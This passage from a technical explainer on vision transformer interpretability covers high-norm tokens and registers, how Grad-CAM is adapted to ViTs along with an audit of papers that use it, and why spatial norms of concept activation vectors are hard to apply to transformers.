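Each object patch gets 1.6% of the attention and appears almost black. It still gets 7.4 times as much attention as a background patch, the same ratio as without the outlier, so capping the brightness scale would make the object visible again. Capping would not fix the dot-product map, because the outlier's score of 20 is close to the genuine score of 15.

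High norms and attention sinks usually occur together, but they are separate phenomena. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as occurring on the same tokens. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), a study of language models, points out that after normalisation, attention depends mainly on a token's direction. Its interventions removed most of the massive activations, but the attention sinks remained.

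### Moving the outliers without retraining

Retraining a large model just to add registers is expensive. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of the high norms in existing models. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms rose sharply after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and the attention sinks appeared immediately after. The same happened at layer 17 in DINOv2 ViT-L.

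Neurons are the intermediate values inside a feed-forward step. In layer 6 of OpenCLIP, fewer than 10 neurons were consistently very active on the strongest outlier, and they were active on the other outliers too. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons register neurons. To find register neurons automatically, they averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier positions of many images and kept the 10 highest for OpenCLIP and the 45 highest for DINOv2.

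They then tested whether these neurons cause the outliers. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation in the image, copied it to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the [CLS] attention moved to the chosen token. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' large activations.

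The chosen token does not have to belong to a patch. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token filled with zeros, which they call a test-time register, and moved the outliers there. The patch tokens then had no outliers, and the attention maps looked as clean as those from models trained with registers.

| | Without registers | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
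| DINOv2, segmentation (mIoU) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| DINOv2, LOST on VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| OpenCLIP, LOST on VOC 2007 | 30.8% | 30.9% | – |

Clean attention maps were not always more accurate. Jiang and colleagues turned the [CLS] attention of the last layer into a foreground mask and compared it with hand-drawn masks. For OpenCLIP, the test-time register raised the overlap (mean IoU) from 34.7 to 40.0, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, overlap barely changed, from 38.3 to 38.9. The version with trained registers had the lowest overlap, 33.9, and the highest pixel accuracy, 91.4%. A viewer could prefer its maps for their smoothness even though they overlap less with the hand-drawn masks.

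The method also gives causal evidence that high-norm tokens lose local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object when a misleading word is written on it. In a test on about 1,000 such images, the word determined CLIP's answer in 50.5% of cases. After Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the text, that share fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text in the image.

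Outliers can also affect a model that receives a ViT's tokens. LLaVA feeds the patch tokens of a CLIP encoder into a language model, and outliers among them attracted the language model's attention. A test-time register in the encoder prevented this. *Mind the Spike* (2026) distinguishes attention sinks that originate in high-norm ViT tokens from those that form inside the language model, and a test-time register in the encoder addresses only the first kind.

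Jiang and colleagues worked mostly with two models, and they note that attention layers or position embeddings may contribute to the outliers as well.

### Storage or a constant term?

Sun and colleagues propose a different role for the high-norm tokens. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an attention head cannot give every token zero weight when it has nothing useful to add. It can instead put its weight on a high-norm token whose value vector is nearly constant. The head then adds almost the same vector for every image, which works like a bias term.

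The evidence comes from replacing activations with their averages. In CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest massive activations to zero lowered accuracy significantly, but setting them to their average over many images hardly changed it. A second test, on DINOv2 models with four registers, replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers could hold no information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the giant model and changed by at most 0.2 points in the smaller ones.

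If a constant is all the model needs, it should be possible to supply one directly. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head a learned extra key k′ and value v′:

softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

A small language model trained with these extra terms performed as well as before and developed no massive activations. Jiang and colleagues did something similar in OpenCLIP without training. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding a fixed key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, to each head restored accuracy to 71.3% and left no high-norm tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists other remedies that change attention, such as gates that let a head add nothing.

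But registers also carry information about the individual image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, used linear probes to predict an image's average colour from DINOv2 features. The average of the patch tokens explained 73.5% of the variance, and adding the four registers raised this to 82.0%. They also trained a decoder to rebuild images from patch tokens and registers. When they replaced only the registers with those from a recoloured version of the image, the average colour of the rebuilt image shifted towards that of the recoloured version.

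The two sets of results are compatible. Registers contain information about the image, as the storage account predicts, but the model can classify ImageNet images without it. The constant term better explains why removing the outliers outright does so much damage. Lappe and Giese found that registers account for much of the final [CLS] output in the giant DINOv2, which suggests that the intact model uses this information anyway. On either account, a bright spot at a high-norm token reflects the model's internal processing and is poor evidence about that part of the image.

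### Which of the original claims held

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) used DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III to test five claims from the 2023 paper. It also included Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), two families that shrink the token grid in stages; PVT uses convolutions between stages. The probing tests counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, so even a model with no separate high-norm group has outliers by this definition.

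Artifacts were high-norm tokens in DINOv2's giant model, but this does not hold in general. In DINOv2-Large, some tokens dominated the [CLS] attention map without standing out in the map of norms. Part of the mismatch may arise because the researchers measured norms at the output of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in this model drop in that layer, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. When screening a model, it is safer to check both norms and attention in more than one layer.

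Model size matters for high-norm tokens within the DINOv2 family, but it doesn't explain the differences between families. Large models had these tokens, but so did DeiT-III-Small, OpenCLIP-Base and a PVT with only 25 million parameters, while DINOv2-Base did not. The norms in OpenCLIP-Base were also higher than in the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge. These results fit what Darcet and colleagues had already seen at the Base size.

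In DINOv2-Giant, OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Medium, patch tokens with very large norms appeared where patches were redundant. The pattern was weak in Swin and absent in PVT.

*Do they hold global instead of local information?* The answer depends on the model and the probe. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary tokens and the second for outliers:

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | Class accuracy (%) |
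|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-Small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-Small | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

In the first three models, outliers are clearly worse than ordinary tokens for recovering pixels and better for predicting the class, as the original paper claimed. Outliers are much worse for predicting position only in DINOv2-Giant. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, even ordinary tokens do poorly on position, so outliers can't do much worse. In the two staged families, information is split differently between outliers and ordinary tokens, and in PVT an outlier's position can be predicted perfectly.

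Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers remove the artifacts without harming performance in DINOv2, where accuracy rose slightly at all four model sizes. They could not test the other model families because no suitable models trained with registers were available. For OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the evidence on trained registers in the reassessed set still comes from Darcet and colleagues.

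### Misplaced peaks without high norms

Removing the high norms does not guarantee that a map will highlight the object. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and [CLS], and counted how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the annotated box around the object. This happened in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, with its averaged features in place of [CLS]. For a ViT trained on labels, the rate was 42.7% without registers and 41.5% with them. For OpenCLIP, it was 39.8% without and 37.6% with. Cosine similarity ignores a token's norm, so a remedy for high norms would not be expected to change this map much.

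Shi and colleagues attribute the misplaced peaks to what they call lazy aggregation. Training rewards only a correct answer for the whole image, and attention lets information travel anywhere, so information about the object spreads into the far more numerous background tokens. Consistent with this, they could cover more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, without lowering the accuracy of a ViT-B/16, while covering the lowest-scoring patches lowered it sharply. The map therefore ranked patches in nearly the reverse order of how much the classifier needed them.

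Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S raised the share of correctly placed peaks from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The researchers also had the model form its image summary by averaging only selected tokens in each channel. This raised the share for the label-trained ViT from 42.7% to 55.1% and removed the high norms. They conclude that high norms are a late symptom of lazy aggregation. The experiment doesn't prove that, since one change to training could remove two separate problems. The original DINO is stronger evidence that misplaced peaks can arise without high norms: it has no high-norm tokens, yet its highest-scoring patch lay on the object in only 45.3% of images, compared with 71.1% for a ResNet trained with the same method.

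## Can Grad-CAM be applied to a vision transformer?

Grad-CAM, the gradient-based successor of class activation mapping, is one of the most common ways to draw a heatmap for an image classifier. It also runs on a vision transformer, but the user must first choose what to treat as the feature maps. The choice is usually obvious in a convolutional network, but a transformer block contains several candidates. These can produce very different heatmaps for the same image and class, or a blank one.

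### The formula for a convolutional layer

Class activation mapping works only in networks that end in average pooling and a linear classifier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by computing the weights from gradients. Let S be the class score before the softmax, fₖ(x, y) the value of channel k at location (x, y), and N the number of locations. The weight of channel k is its average gradient:

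αₖ = (1/N) × the sum over all locations of ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y)

The heatmap adds up the weighted channels, and a function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero:

L(x, y) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y))

Take a layer with a 2 × 2 grid and two channels:

| Location | Channel 1 | Its gradient | Channel 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
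| Top right | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average (0.5 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2, and those of channel 2 average −0.1. The top left location therefore scores 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. The bottom left scores 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, even though both of its gradients are zero, which means a small change there would not affect the class score. Its brightness comes from channel weights determined by the gradients at the two upper locations. Applying those weights at the bottom left is reasonable if channel 1 represents the same pattern everywhere, as it does in a convolutional layer.

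Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the class score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and localised objects less well. They recommend the last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between class-specific features and spatial detail.

If the network ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, αₖ equals the classifier's weight wₖ up to a constant factor, and Grad-CAM gives the class activation map without its negative values. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the two methods localised objects about equally well. Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5% and a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 57.2% and 45.1% for class activation mapping. But class activation mapping required a modified network, whose top-1 classification error was three percentage points higher.

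### The choices on a vision transformer

In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, a taxonomy and audit from August 2026, Wall, Wang and colleagues set out what a user must decide before running the formula on a ViT.

In a convolutional network, Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, because the grid usually shrinks with depth while the features become more class-specific. All 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 have the same 14 × 14 patch grid, so resolution is no reason to prefer one layer over another.

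*The tensor.* A tensor is an array of numbers, and each transformer block computes at least six that could serve as feature maps:

| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | What takes the place of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first layer normalisation | 197 × 768 | the 768 numbers in each token |
| Attention weights | 12 × 197 × 197 | the 12 heads |
| Output of each attention head | 12 × 197 × 64 | the 64 numbers in each head |
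| Output of the second layer normalisation | 197 × 768 | the 768 numbers in each token |
| Output of the feed-forward layer | 197 × 768 | the 768 numbers in each token |
| Output of the block, after the residual connection | 197 × 768 | the 768 numbers in each token |

A Grad-CAM map made from tokens shows where certain features are strong, while a map made from attention weights shows how strongly one token draws on others. The output of a block's first layer normalisation comes before that block's attention step, so Wall and colleagues describe it as free of relationships between patches. This is strictly true only in the first block, because tokens entering block 12, for example, have already been through 11 rounds of attention.

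*The source of the gradients.* The user can average the gradients over the patch tokens, as in the original formula, or take only the gradient at [CLS]. Suppose the four locations in the example are patch tokens in a middle layer of a ViT, and the gradient at [CLS] is −0.1 for channel 1 and 0.3 for channel 2. The choice then changes the map completely:

| Gradients from | α₁ | α₂ | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
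|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four patch tokens | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| [CLS] only | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All five tokens | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |

The top left of the heatmap is brightest when the weights come from the patch tokens, but it is black and the top right is brightest when they come from [CLS]. Using [CLS] gradients assumes that a channel has the same meaning in [CLS] as in a patch token, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

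When applying Grad-CAM to attention weights or head outputs, the user can sum the heads and then apply the ReLU, or apply the ReLU to each head and then sum. If one head contributes 0.6 at a patch and another contributes −0.5, the first order gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.6.

The user has to remove [CLS] and any register tokens, then reshape the remaining tokens into a grid. The example in *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, from the documentation of the library pytorch-grad-cam, starts with 145 tokens, drops [CLS] and arranges the other 144 in a 12 × 12 grid.

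Some papers change the formula itself. Wall and colleagues describe a lung-nodule classifier by Xue, Ma and colleagues (2025) whose version of Grad-CAM averages gradients over the channels of each token, giving one weight per token instead of one per channel. The published formula then sums over the tokens, so taken literally it produces one number per channel instead of a map. Other adaptations skip the averaging and multiply each value by its own gradient, which would give the bottom left location in the 2 × 2 example a score of 0 instead of 0.3.

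### Why a map can go blank

Many ViTs compute the class score from the final [CLS] token alone. Let z_CLS be that token, zᵢ the final token of patch i, w the classifier's weights for the class and b its bias. Leaving out the final layer normalisation,

S = w · z_CLS + b, so ∂S/∂zᵢ = 0 for every patch i.

Averaging zeros gives αₖ = 0 for every channel, so L is zero everywhere.

If the model instead averages its N patch tokens before the classifier,

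S = w · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ + b, so ∂S/∂zᵢ = w/N for every patch i.

Every location receives the same gradient, as in a convolutional network with average pooling, and Grad-CAM again gives the class activation map without its negative values.

Final layer normalisation doesn't change the result for [CLS], because it treats each token separately. In the averaging model, the gradients stay equal across patches if normalisation comes after the averaging, but they can differ if it comes before, because each token has its own scale. Models that pool their final tokens with learned attention also give each patch token its own gradient, so a missing gradient doesn't leave their maps blank.

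In a [CLS] model, no information moves between tokens after the last block's attention step. The gradients at patch positions are therefore zero in the attention head outputs, the second normalisation, the feed-forward output and the block output. This leaves two options in the last block. One is the output of the first normalisation, where patch tokens still affect the score because they supply the keys and values from which [CLS] collects information. The other is the attention weights in the [CLS] row, which also affect the score.

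Both options are used in practice. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* lists the first layer normalisation of the last block as the usual choice for a ViT, and the whole last block for ResNet50. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) instead uses the attention weights of the last layer, citing the sparse gradients. It keeps the [CLS] row, removes the entry for [CLS] itself, reshapes the rest to the patch grid and treats the heads as channels. For a ViT-B/16, this gives a 14 × 14 grid with 12 channels.

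Taking the gradient from [CLS] also avoids a blank map, even at the output of the last block. Grad-CAM then uses the classifier's own weights, and the map shows how each final patch token would score if the classifier received it in place of [CLS]. But the model never makes that calculation, and changing these patch tokens would not change its answer. Cheng (2025) points out that reading the class from [CLS] also leaves the other tokens of the last layer untrained. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a [CLS] classifier still recognised the class from most final patch tokens in their model, so such a map may show where class information is present, but it cannot show which of these tokens led to the decision.

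Scaling can also hide the problem. Software usually stretches a map so that its lowest value becomes black and its highest becomes fully bright, so a map whose values are all tiny but not exactly equal can look like an ordinary heatmap with strong contrast. A user can check for this by looking at the size of the gradients before scaling.

### What published papers report

To find out how often papers explain these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from three open-access collections: the Computer Vision Foundation's archive, the NeurIPS conference proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*. This left about 550 candidates, which they screened by hand for papers that actually applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a ViT. They also added earlier works that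 the selected papers relied on for their adaptations.

The final set has 175 papers. The researchers read them all and recorded, among other things, the type of model, the task, what the heatmaps were for and which sources supported the method:

| What the paper cites or explains | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own justification, or an earlier ViT adaptation that it follows | 26 | 15% |
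| A work with a ViT adaptation, without stating that it uses the method | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code library | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced an adaptation or specified one well enough to count as distinct, and the other 13 followed one of these. Some of the first 13 still left out details such as the exact tensor or the order of averaging.

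Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only for illustration, 17 used it for quantitative analysis, and 23 used it as a working part of a method, for example to choose which patches to mask. In those 23, an unclear choice can change the system's results as well as a figure in the paper.

Models that combine images and text, which 54 of the papers dealt with, add further choices. Many use cross-attention, in which text tokens collect information from image tokens. The attention weights have one row per text token and one column per image token, so each row can form an image map for one word. The cross-attention output has rows only for text tokens, so it cannot be rearranged into an image. The most widely used adaptation in the audit comes from ALBEF, an image-text model, and eight other papers followed it. It computes Grad-CAM on cross-attention weights and averages the result over heads and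 words. A map made this way for the word "dog" does not measure the same thing as a classifier's map for the class "dog".

Wall and colleagues illustrated how much these choices matter by drawing maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which a ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Twelve layers, six tensors and two sources of gradients give 144 combinations, and plain [CLS] attention adds 12 more. Some maps concentrated on the dog, others on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer, where maps with weights from the patch tokens could be nearly blank.

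A phrase such as "we used Grad-CAM on a ViT" therefore doesn't identify a method. Researchers who report only this can also pick the most convincing picture, knowingly or not, and readers can't tell.

The variety of the maps is more informative than the count, because several of the combinations are blank by construction and neighbouring layers may give similar pictures. A single photograph also can't show how often the maps disagree or which of them are right. Wall and colleagues present these images as examples, not as a benchmark.

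The percentages also have limits. The search left out most papers from other conferences, journals and preprint collections, and its data for 2026 were incomplete. The researchers counted Swin and other token-based designs as ViTs, although the original formula needs less adaptation in Swin. They often had to infer a method from an incomplete description.

At least one of the audit's judgements looks too strict. It says that *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* does not fully specify how it treats the heads, but that paper's appendix states that the heads serve as channels. The audit also measures how completely papers report their method, not the quality of their heatmaps. A paper that cites only the 2016 method may have used a sensible adaptation in its code, and a fully specified adaptation can still produce misleading maps. The finding that most papers in the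 sample don't fully specify their method is well supported, but it doesn't show that most of their maps are wrong.

### What a specified adaptation can do

A complete description can be short, for example "Grad-CAM on the output of the first layer normalisation in block 12 of a ViT-B/16, using the class score before the softmax and gradients averaged over the 196 patch tokens, with [CLS] removed and the result scaled up from 14 × 14." Anyone with the model's weights and the image could reproduce that map. A reference to a full description can also be enough. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) states that it applies Grad-CAM to the final self-attention layer of a ViT-B/16, and cites the 2020 adaptation based on attention weights.

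*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) gives full formulas for a version of Grad-CAM for vision transformers. This version uses the tokens as activations, averages the gradients over all tokens including [CLS], and then scores the patch tokens. For ViT-B/16, the researchers chose layer 8 because it gave the best results. They also tested leaving [CLS] out of the average, which made little difference on OpenImagesV7, a collection of varied photographs in which annotators have marked individual points. The mIoU at those points was 8.7 with [CLS] and 8.2 without. The researchers consider both versions valid.

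They compared this version with other methods on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Using an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they turned each heatmap into a mask by keeping everything above half of the maximum brightness:

| Method | Correctly labelled pixels | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] attention in the last layer | 65.7% | 43.8 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 70.3% | 44.5 |
| LeGrad | 77.5% | 58.7 |

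Grad-CAM clearly captured some information about the object's location, and it did slightly better than plain attention. It was much weaker on OpenImagesV7, where it scored 8.7 for ViT-B/16, 2.8 for ViT-L/14 and 2.5 for ViT-H/14, even though the researchers searched for the best layer. LeGrad scored between 46 and 49 on all three. An adaptation that works tolerably at one model size may therefore fail at another.

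These results come from the developers of a competing method, so independent comparisons are a better guide to which method to use. All the other methods in the test also scored below 10 on ViT-B/16. The fixed threshold may partly explain these low scores, because a single bright high-norm token can raise the maximum so much that the whole object falls below half of it.

Bousselham and colleagues also tested AttentionCAM, which weights the last layer's attention maps by their gradients. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* uses the name GradCAM for nearly the same calculation. On OpenImagesV7 with ViT-B/16, AttentionCAM scored 5.9, compared with 8.7 for the version applied to tokens. A published "Grad-CAM" score for a ViT therefore applies only to the version tested.

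Choosing a layer by its localisation score also has a drawback, because it favours maps that match the outlines people drew, even when the model relies on something else, such as the background. This is reasonable for finding objects, but to explain a decision, the user needs to test what the model relies on and should choose the layer before looking at the images to be explained.

### Reshaping tokens into a grid

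Wall and colleagues treat reshaping as a visualisation step that does not imply any spatial structure inside the model. It is legitimate as a way to arrange the tokens, because a standard ViT never changes their order. The token at row 3, column 5 of the grid is the one that began as the image patch at that position. Rearranging the tokens also loses no information.

The resulting picture usually also suggests that the part of the photograph under a bright cell contributed to the class score. That claim needs evidence that the token still mainly describes its own patch and that the score depends on this content.

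Grad-CAM's gradients supply only part of this evidence. They measure how the score would respond to a small change in a token, not to a change in the patch of the photograph. If a token in layer 11 contains information about a dog on the other side of the image, its gradient can be large even though its own patch shows only grass. Averaging the gradients weakens the link further, because gradients at other positions can make a token bright, as at the bottom left location in the 2 × 2 example. A direct test is to alter the patch, run the image through the model again and see whether the class score changes.

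## Why are the spatial norms of a concept vector not available for a vision transformer?

A Grad-CAM map highlights regions of an image but doesn't show which visual property mattered in them. A bright patch on a zebra could reflect its stripes, colour or outline. With concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the user picks a concept such as "striped", finds a direction for it inside the network and measures how a class score changes along that direction.

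In a convolutional network, a concept vector also shows where in the layer the concept direction acts. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simple way to display this, called spatial norms, and states that it cannot be used for transformers.

### From a concept to a TCAV score

Making a CAV requires a probe dataset with two sets of images: positive examples that contain the concept, and negative examples, which are usually random images. Researchers run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer as one long vector a per image, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form the CAV, v:

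a · v + b > 0 for images with the concept, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for the others.

The separation is rarely perfect. Nicolson and colleagues give 80 to 95% as the typical accuracy.

Now let h(a) be the class score as a function of the activations in that layer. The directional derivative for one image is

S = ∇h(a) · v

S is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 150 out of 200 zebra photographs, the TCAV score of "striped" for "zebra" is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of S, so an image with a barely positive S adds as much as one with a large positive S.

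Random directions also get TCAV scores, often close to 0.5, so a concept's score means little without a baseline. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same positive images and a different random negative set. They compared the scores with those of CAVs trained to separate one random set from another, and accepted a concept only if the two average scores differed with a p-value below 0.01.

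Even a significant score is based on a gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature, not how much the model used that feature (Nicolson, 2024, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, doctoral thesis). Users often want to know how much the model used the feature, and read the score that way.

A CAV can also pick up anything else that separates the two sets of images. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which they could control which concepts occur together. Each image contains four objects with a colour, a shape and a texture. In one version, triangles were the only red objects, so the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became similar. As a result, the CAV for "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. The researchers consider it unlikely that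 the network relied on red, because it recognised all 2,374 images of striped triangles in the test set.

A CAV can encode location in the same way. If the stripes are on the left in every positive image, the classifier may learn "stripes on the left" while the user labels the vector "striped". Spatial norms make this kind of error visible.

### How to calculate spatial norms

Before training the classifier, Nicolson and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's activations, with height H, width W and D channels, into a vector of H × W × D numbers. The classifier therefore learns a separate weight for each channel at each location, and they can put the finished CAV back into the original shape. Every location then has a slice of D weights, v(x, y), and its spatial norm is the length of that slice:

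‖v(x, y)‖ = √(Σₖ vₖ(x, y)²)

No test image enters the calculation. The norms describe the concept vector itself, unlike a Grad-CAM map, which describes one image.

Take a layer with a 2 × 2 grid and two channels. Training on the eight flattened activations gives the CAV (3, 4, 0, 0, 3, −3, 0.3, 0.4), which reshapes as follows:

| Location | CAV slice | Spatial norm | Mean of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
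| Top left | (3, 4) | 5 | 3.5 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (3, −3) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The norms are large on the left and close to zero on the right, so this CAV responds mainly to activations on the left.

The bottom left shows why Nicolson and colleagues prefer the norm to the mean. The two weights there, 3 and −3, average to zero, which makes the location look irrelevant. But if the gradient of the class score there is (1, −1), the location contributes 3 × 1 + (−3) × (−1) = 6 to the directional derivative. The norm of 4.2 correctly shows that the location can have a large effect. Since the norm has no sign, Nicolson and colleagues suggest also looking at the mean for the direction of the effect. The mean is only a hint, because the direction also depends on the gradients.

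### What the norms show in convolutional networks

To test whether the norms follow a concept's location, Nicolson and colleagues made spatially restricted probe sets, in which the concept appears only in certain places. For Elements, they generated images with red objects only on the left or only on the right. They could not move objects in ImageNet photographs, so they took images with striped textures and greyed out either the middle or the edges.

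In both cases, the locations with the highest norms roughly matched the places where the concept had appeared. The norms were close to zero in some other regions, so the gradients there contribute almost nothing to S. When the concept could appear anywhere, the average norms were uniform across the grid.

That uniformity holds only for averages over many CAVs. When single CAVs for "striped" were trained in a late layer of a ResNet, each with a different random negative set, their norms were uneven and the pattern differed each time. Part of the unevenness in a single CAV's norms therefore comes from the choice of negative images. A user who trained only one CAV could easily mistake that unevenness for evidence that the concept is tied to a particular location.

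The location of a concept also affected TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the CAVs for "striped", "triangle", "striped left" and "triangle left" all had high scores, while the scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on where they were, as the class definition requires. The researchers also found ImageNet classes, including "anemone fish" and "spiny lobster", for which the edge and middle versions of a concept had scores on opposite sides of the random baseline.

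### Dark corners and dark borders in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues also applied their methods to skin cancer diagnosis, in an experiment modelled on a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks. They also made CAVs for three features of the photographs that a classifier might wrongly rely on: black corners left by a circular lens opening, black borders and rulers. They made 30 CAVs for each concept, each using 70 images of the concept.

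The norms for the clinical concepts were highest in the centre, where the dataset requires the skin lesion to be. In the earlier of the layers tested, "dark corners" had high norms in the corners, as expected. "Dark borders" had high norms mainly at the top, which suggested that the CAV would not represent borders on the other sides well. The researchers suspected a bias in the probe images and retrained the CAVs on randomly flipped copies. Accuracy improved, but the norms for "dark borders" became only slightly less one-sided. They concluded that the probe set had been biased and that the network also represents dark borders unevenly.

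The later layers showed less spatial distinction, and their CAVs for dark corners and dark borders were less accurate. So even in a convolutional network, the link between a slice of the CAV and a place in the image can weaken with depth, plausibly because late layers have wide receptive fields.

The clinical concepts also show that spatial norm maps can look right when the CAVs are poor. With random negative images, the CAVs' accuracy was only 50 to 65%. Using images labelled as lacking the feature raised it to between 60 and 75%, but then concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues did not trust either set of clinical CAVs to give meaningful TCAV scores. A map centred on the lesion shows that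 the vector responds to something about the lesion, which need not be the feature in its label.

They still recommend looking at spatial norms whenever one uses CAVs. They reviewed papers in medical imaging and computer vision that use CAVs, and almost none had checked how location, entangled concepts or the choice of layer affected the results.

### The experiment with a vision transformer

In an appendix to *Explaining Explainability* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025), Nicolson and colleagues describe a small experiment with a ViT-B/16. They took a model pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on the version of Elements with location-dependent classes. They then calculated TCAV scores for "striped triangles on the left" and "striped triangles on the right".

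The left and right versions of a concept had different TCAV scores, but they varied substantially less than in a ResNet-50 trained on the same kind of data. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that CAVs in a ViT can depend on location, and ask for more extensive experiments on the effect of architecture.

They introduce the experiment by saying that spatial norms cannot display this dependence in a transformer, but they give no reason. In describing the experiment, they also don't specify which layers they used, or whether the activations came from [CLS], an average of the tokens or all tokens together. Nicolson's thesis contains the same account of spatial norms for convolutional networks, but its appendix on spatial dependence has no ViT experiment and does not explain why transformers would be excluded.

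The choice of activations matters because TCAV scores can differ between left and right even without a grid. *Explaining Explainability* defines a layer as spatially dependent if some function can recover the concept's location from its activations. A [CLS] token can meet that definition. The ViT had been fine-tuned to tell "striped triangles on the left" from "striped triangles on the right", and a model that reads its class from [CLS] can do this only if the final [CLS] token contains information about the side.

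Independent evidence indicates that ViTs can represent position in this way. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers and found some that specialise in encoding spatial position. A CAV could combine such features with a feature for stripes to form a direction for "stripes on the left" within the channels of a single token.

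The following explanation therefore comes from analyzing the two architectures, not from Nicolson and colleagues. The obstacle depends on which tokens the CAV uses.

### Which activations have a location axis?

In a ViT-B/16, there are three obvious ways to build the activation vector for an image:

| Activations | Numbers per image | What reshaping gives |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] only | 768 | one slice, so one norm |
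| Average of the patch tokens | 768 | one slice, so one norm |
| All patch tokens, flattened | 196 × 768 = 150,528 | 14 × 14 slices, so 196 norms |

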